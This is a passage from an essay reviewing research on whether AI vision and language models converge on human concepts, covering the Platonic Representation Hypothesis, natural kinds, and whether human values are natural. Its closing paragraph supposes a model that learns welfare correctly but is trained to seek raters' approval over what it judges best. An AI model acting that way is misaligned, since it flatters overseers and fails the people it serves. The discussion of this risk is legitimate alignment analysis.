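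Whether inherited agreement is a problem also depends on the purpose. A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* doubted the strong form of the hypothesis but was optimistic about alignment, partly because training on pictures with English captions pushes a model to learn English-language concepts. This may help a machine understand instructions, but it also makes the machine's agreement with people poor evidence that those concepts are natural.

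### Models that learn without labels

Self-supervised vision models are less open to the objection because they learn from pictures alone, for instance by recognising altered versions of the same picture. If they matched people as well as other models do, copied labels couldn't explain their agreement with people.

So far, vision models trained without labels or captions mostly match people less well than models trained with them. *Language modulates vision* (2025) compared MoCo, which learns from images alone, with a classifier trained on labels and with CLIP, which is trained on captioned images. Across three sets of human judgments, including those for THINGS, MoCo matched people least well and CLIP matched them best.

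*Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) reports a stricter test using the 1,854 THINGS objects. The researchers removed the object names from the human and model similarity data, then tried to match the objects using only the pattern of similarities. Some models trained with labels or captions matched around 10 per cent of the objects correctly. The best self-supervised model matched 1.46 per cent, or about 27 objects. The researchers describe this as chance level, but random matching would get about one right on average, so the model may have captured a little of the fine structure. Its match on broad categories was better but still modest.

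Labels may help by teaching a network to ignore differences that people ignore, rather than by supplying detailed human categories. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), networks trained on very coarse distinctions matched human judgments of THINGS objects better than a network trained on 1,000 labels, CLIP, and the self-supervised model DINO. A network therefore needs much less supervision than ImageNet provides to match these judgments, but these networks still had some.

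Even self-supervised models aren't fully independent of people, because they learn from photographs that people chose to take, usually with an object of interest in the middle of the frame. A camera fixed to a wandering animal would produce very different photographs.

These results combine many kinds of object, so they don't show whether the match is better for animals. For social scenes, Garcia and Isik found that video models trained without labels initially matched people much less closely than the best caption model did. Self-supervised models have limited agreement with people on both living kinds and social concepts, so they provide little evidence that agreement is closer for living kinds.

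### Matching words to pictures without a dictionary

In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) asked whether someone could match words to pictures using only the relations within each set. They were interested in how children learn words with so little instruction. If the world shapes both text and pictures, the word "dog" should relate to other words much as pictures of dogs relate to other pictures.

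Here is a small invented example:

| Pair | Similarity in text | Similarity in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Dog and car | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Cat and car | 0.1 | 0.2 |

With the correct matching, the two columns have the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. If someone matches the word "dog" to pictures of cats and "cat" to pictures of dogs, the correlation falls to 0.5. If they swap "dog" and "car" instead, it falls to −1. A learner could therefore look for the matching with the highest correlation without anyone naming the pictures.

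Roads and Love built one system from a large collection of web text and another from about nine million images. They sampled thousands of possible matchings between their concepts and measured whether those with higher correlations were also more accurate. The relationship was weak with 10 concepts (0.16), but it rose to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300, because each concept's pattern of similarities becomes more distinctive as the system grows. These figures measure how reliably a better fit indicated a more accurate matching, not how alike the two systems were. Roads and Love left open how a learner could search through so many possible matchings.

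The image system was not fully independent, because it recorded which labels appeared together on the same image, and those labels came from people or machines. Roads and Love therefore also tested a network that had learned from unlabelled pixels, and the alignment was still relatively high. This is some of the best evidence that pictures and text share structure that labels didn't create. But the text came from people who can see, so it reflects human perception as well as the world.

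The study used birds, fruits and musical instruments only to compare kinds of error. Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as apple and pear, lowered the correlation by 0.16 per cent on average, while swapping concepts from different groups lowered it by 1.31 per cent. The method is therefore much better at telling fruits from violins than apples from pears. Roads and Love didn't report whether birds aligned better than instruments, and they didn't test values.

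### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether the networks are trained on pictures or text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In the analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and a capable network learns to represent the things that cast them.

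Their mathematical argument starts with an idealised world made up of separate events. A network that learns which observations occur close together can end up with similarities of this form:

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

P(a) and P(b) are how often each observation occurs, and P(a, b) is how often they occur together. Suppose dogs appear at 10 per cent of moments, leads at 5 per cent and both at 2 per cent. They appear together four times as often as they would by chance (0.02 / 0.005), so the logarithm is about 1.4. If every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, each unique to that event, the probabilities are the same for pictures as for sentences. A vision model and a language model should then learn the same similarities.

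Real pictures and sentences don't carry all the same information. Huh and colleagues ask how an image could convey a belief in freedom of speech, and suggest that two models can align only as far as their inputs share information. This implies that vision and language models should align better on herons than on judges, since pictures and text share more information about herons. But the limit applies to comparisons between vision and language models, so two language models could still converge on the same concept of a judge.

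Huh and colleagues tested the claim with pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture-caption pair, they found the ten nearest pictures according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then counted how many pairs were on both lists. More capable language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the shared fraction reached only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. Chance would give about 0.01 for a set of 1,024 pairs.

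### How much do the models converge?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) have since challenged these results in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They point out that similarity scores can rise with a network's size even if two networks have nothing in common. Larger networks have longer vectors, which raises some scores by chance. They also have more layers, which gives more chances for a high score because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs many times and recomputed the score each time to see how high it could get by chance.

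The correction weakened the relationship between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, but the relationship for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are becoming more alike in which things they represent as close to each other, but not in how far apart they represent them.

Even the agreement about neighbours may be crude. With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours among 15 million pictures and captions, the agreement score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language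 models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the collection's size can't be the only reason for the fall.

Agreement between vision and language models remained stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection as neighbours. They conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also think that overlapping internet data could explain the broad agreement, which raises the objection about copying again.

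The dispute is partly about what should count as convergence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that models share relations between items rather than exact distances. One of its measures is the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every item. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that about 88 per cent of the links shared by vision and language models join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little to the neighbour test.

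Shi and colleagues argue that the other studies disagree because some use stricter tests than others. Two models with the same distances must have the same neighbours, but the reverse isn't true. They also show that Gröger's correction can remove a real trend when researchers take the best match over many layers. At a fixed layer, overall similarity still rose with the size of the language model. Global convergence is therefore still unresolved, while agreement on broad groupings is fairly secure.

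None of these studies reports separate results for living kinds, artefacts and social concepts, so they provide no evidence that models converge more on animals than on values. The agreement they found is also at the level of distinguishing birds from cars, whereas folk biology is largely about which birds belong together.

### Would convergence show that the categories are natural?

Convergence among models would not show that they have found the world's own categories. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) criticizes Huh and colleagues for naming a probability distribution over events as the endpoint, because a distribution is not itself a representation.

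*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this problem to the disjunction problem, an old puzzle in philosophy. If part of a network responds to animals and also to empty cages, it might represent animals and sometimes make mistakes, or it might correctly represent "animal or cage". VGG's animal dimension behaved much like this in the study by Mahner and colleagues. Two networks trained on similar photographs could both have such a dimension, and their agreement wouldn't settle what it represents. A more modest version of the hypothesis is that models converge on the structure that generates their observations, which for today's models includes people's habits of photographing and writing.

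Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, considers what we could learn about natural kinds from neural networks. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine thought that an innate sense of similarity helps people find natural kinds. If networks without that sense developed the same concepts as people, it would suggest that people form these concepts to solve difficult prediction problems. This would count against Atran's view that some agreement about plants and animals comes from an evolved faculty, but only if the networks hadn't learned the concepts from people who have that faculty.

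Networks also learn categories that people don't use, such as textures that help to predict a label. Freiesleben describes Cameron Buckner's suggestion that these categories could help us understand natural kinds, since some may be real patterns that people have missed. Florian Boge is more sceptical that networks learn concepts at all. He argues that they develop "functional concept proxies", which function like a concept in some contexts without capturing its meaning. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn a mixture of human and non-human concepts.

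Agreement between a network and people is neither necessary nor sufficient for a category to be a natural kind. A network could discover a real kind that people have overlooked. A network and a person could also agree on a grouping that biologists reject, such as putting the opossum with skunks and porcupines.

### Are human values natural?

Some readers of Wentworth's post *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* doubted that the hypothesis extends to values. One commented that a learner can recover a concept from the world only if the concept depends mainly on the thing it refers to. That condition is more plausible for trees than for justice. There may be a natural idea of justice that any group of cooperating agents would need, but the human idea also depends on social instincts, which evolved through a long series of accidents.

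Wentworth replied that minds needn't share every concept. People on a tropical island, for example, may have no concept of snow. But natural concepts are separate from one another, so two people who both have a concept of snow won't have slightly different ones. Otherwise, Wentworth argues, nobody could learn what a word means from a few examples.

This reply works better for near misses than for justice. People may use "justice" to mean that everyone gets an equal share, what they need, or what they deserve. Each idea could be clear and easy to learn, and a machine could still settle on a different one than the person instructing it has in mind.

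Another reader argued that concepts depend on people's purposes. Traditional Polynesian navigators track a voyage by picturing a third island and following its position against the stars. Some anthropologists mistook this island, which may be imaginary, for an emergency refuge. American law once gave landowners everything above their land, but the arrival of aeroplanes changed what ownership covered. If purposes shape concepts this way, a machine with different purposes might form different concepts.

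A good reply to these doubts, also from the discussion, is that a concept that starts as a historical accident can become natural once influential people use it, because others then need it to predict what will happen. Wentworth agreed. For example, nobody can predict what a court will do without some grasp of what its judges consider fair. A machine that has to predict people therefore benefits from learning their concepts of justice and welfare, even if those concepts arose by accident. This weakens the premise that the world gives learners little reason to settle on human values, at least for machines that learn about a world with people in it.

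### Understanding welfare and caring about it

Wentworth also suggests that the inputs to human values, the things people care about, are natural concepts such as trees and other people. A machine could share all of those concepts and still have a different view of how to treat people. Having a concept is different from using it as people do, and both are different from caring about what it refers to.

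A model has a concept of welfare, at least roughly, if it can tell who is doing well and who is not. It uses the concept as people do if it also draws similar comparisons and conclusions, for example that loneliness can harm someone who is physically healthy. Most of the studies of similarity, ratings and lists measure this kind of use. A low score doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, since models often omit information from their lists that they give when asked directly.

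Caring about welfare means choosing actions because they make people better off. A con artist may understand trust very well and use that understanding to exploit people. An honest person and a con artist could give identical similarity judgments, so these judgments can't show whether someone who understands trust also cares about people's welfare.

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* treats learning human values and acting on them as separate problems. The post gives about a 10 per cent chance that AI would end up aligned if developers continued with current methods. A model might learn an accurate concept of welfare from text, but later training might reward answers that its raters like. It could then learn to aim for the raters' approval even when, by its own concept of welfare, another answer would do more good.
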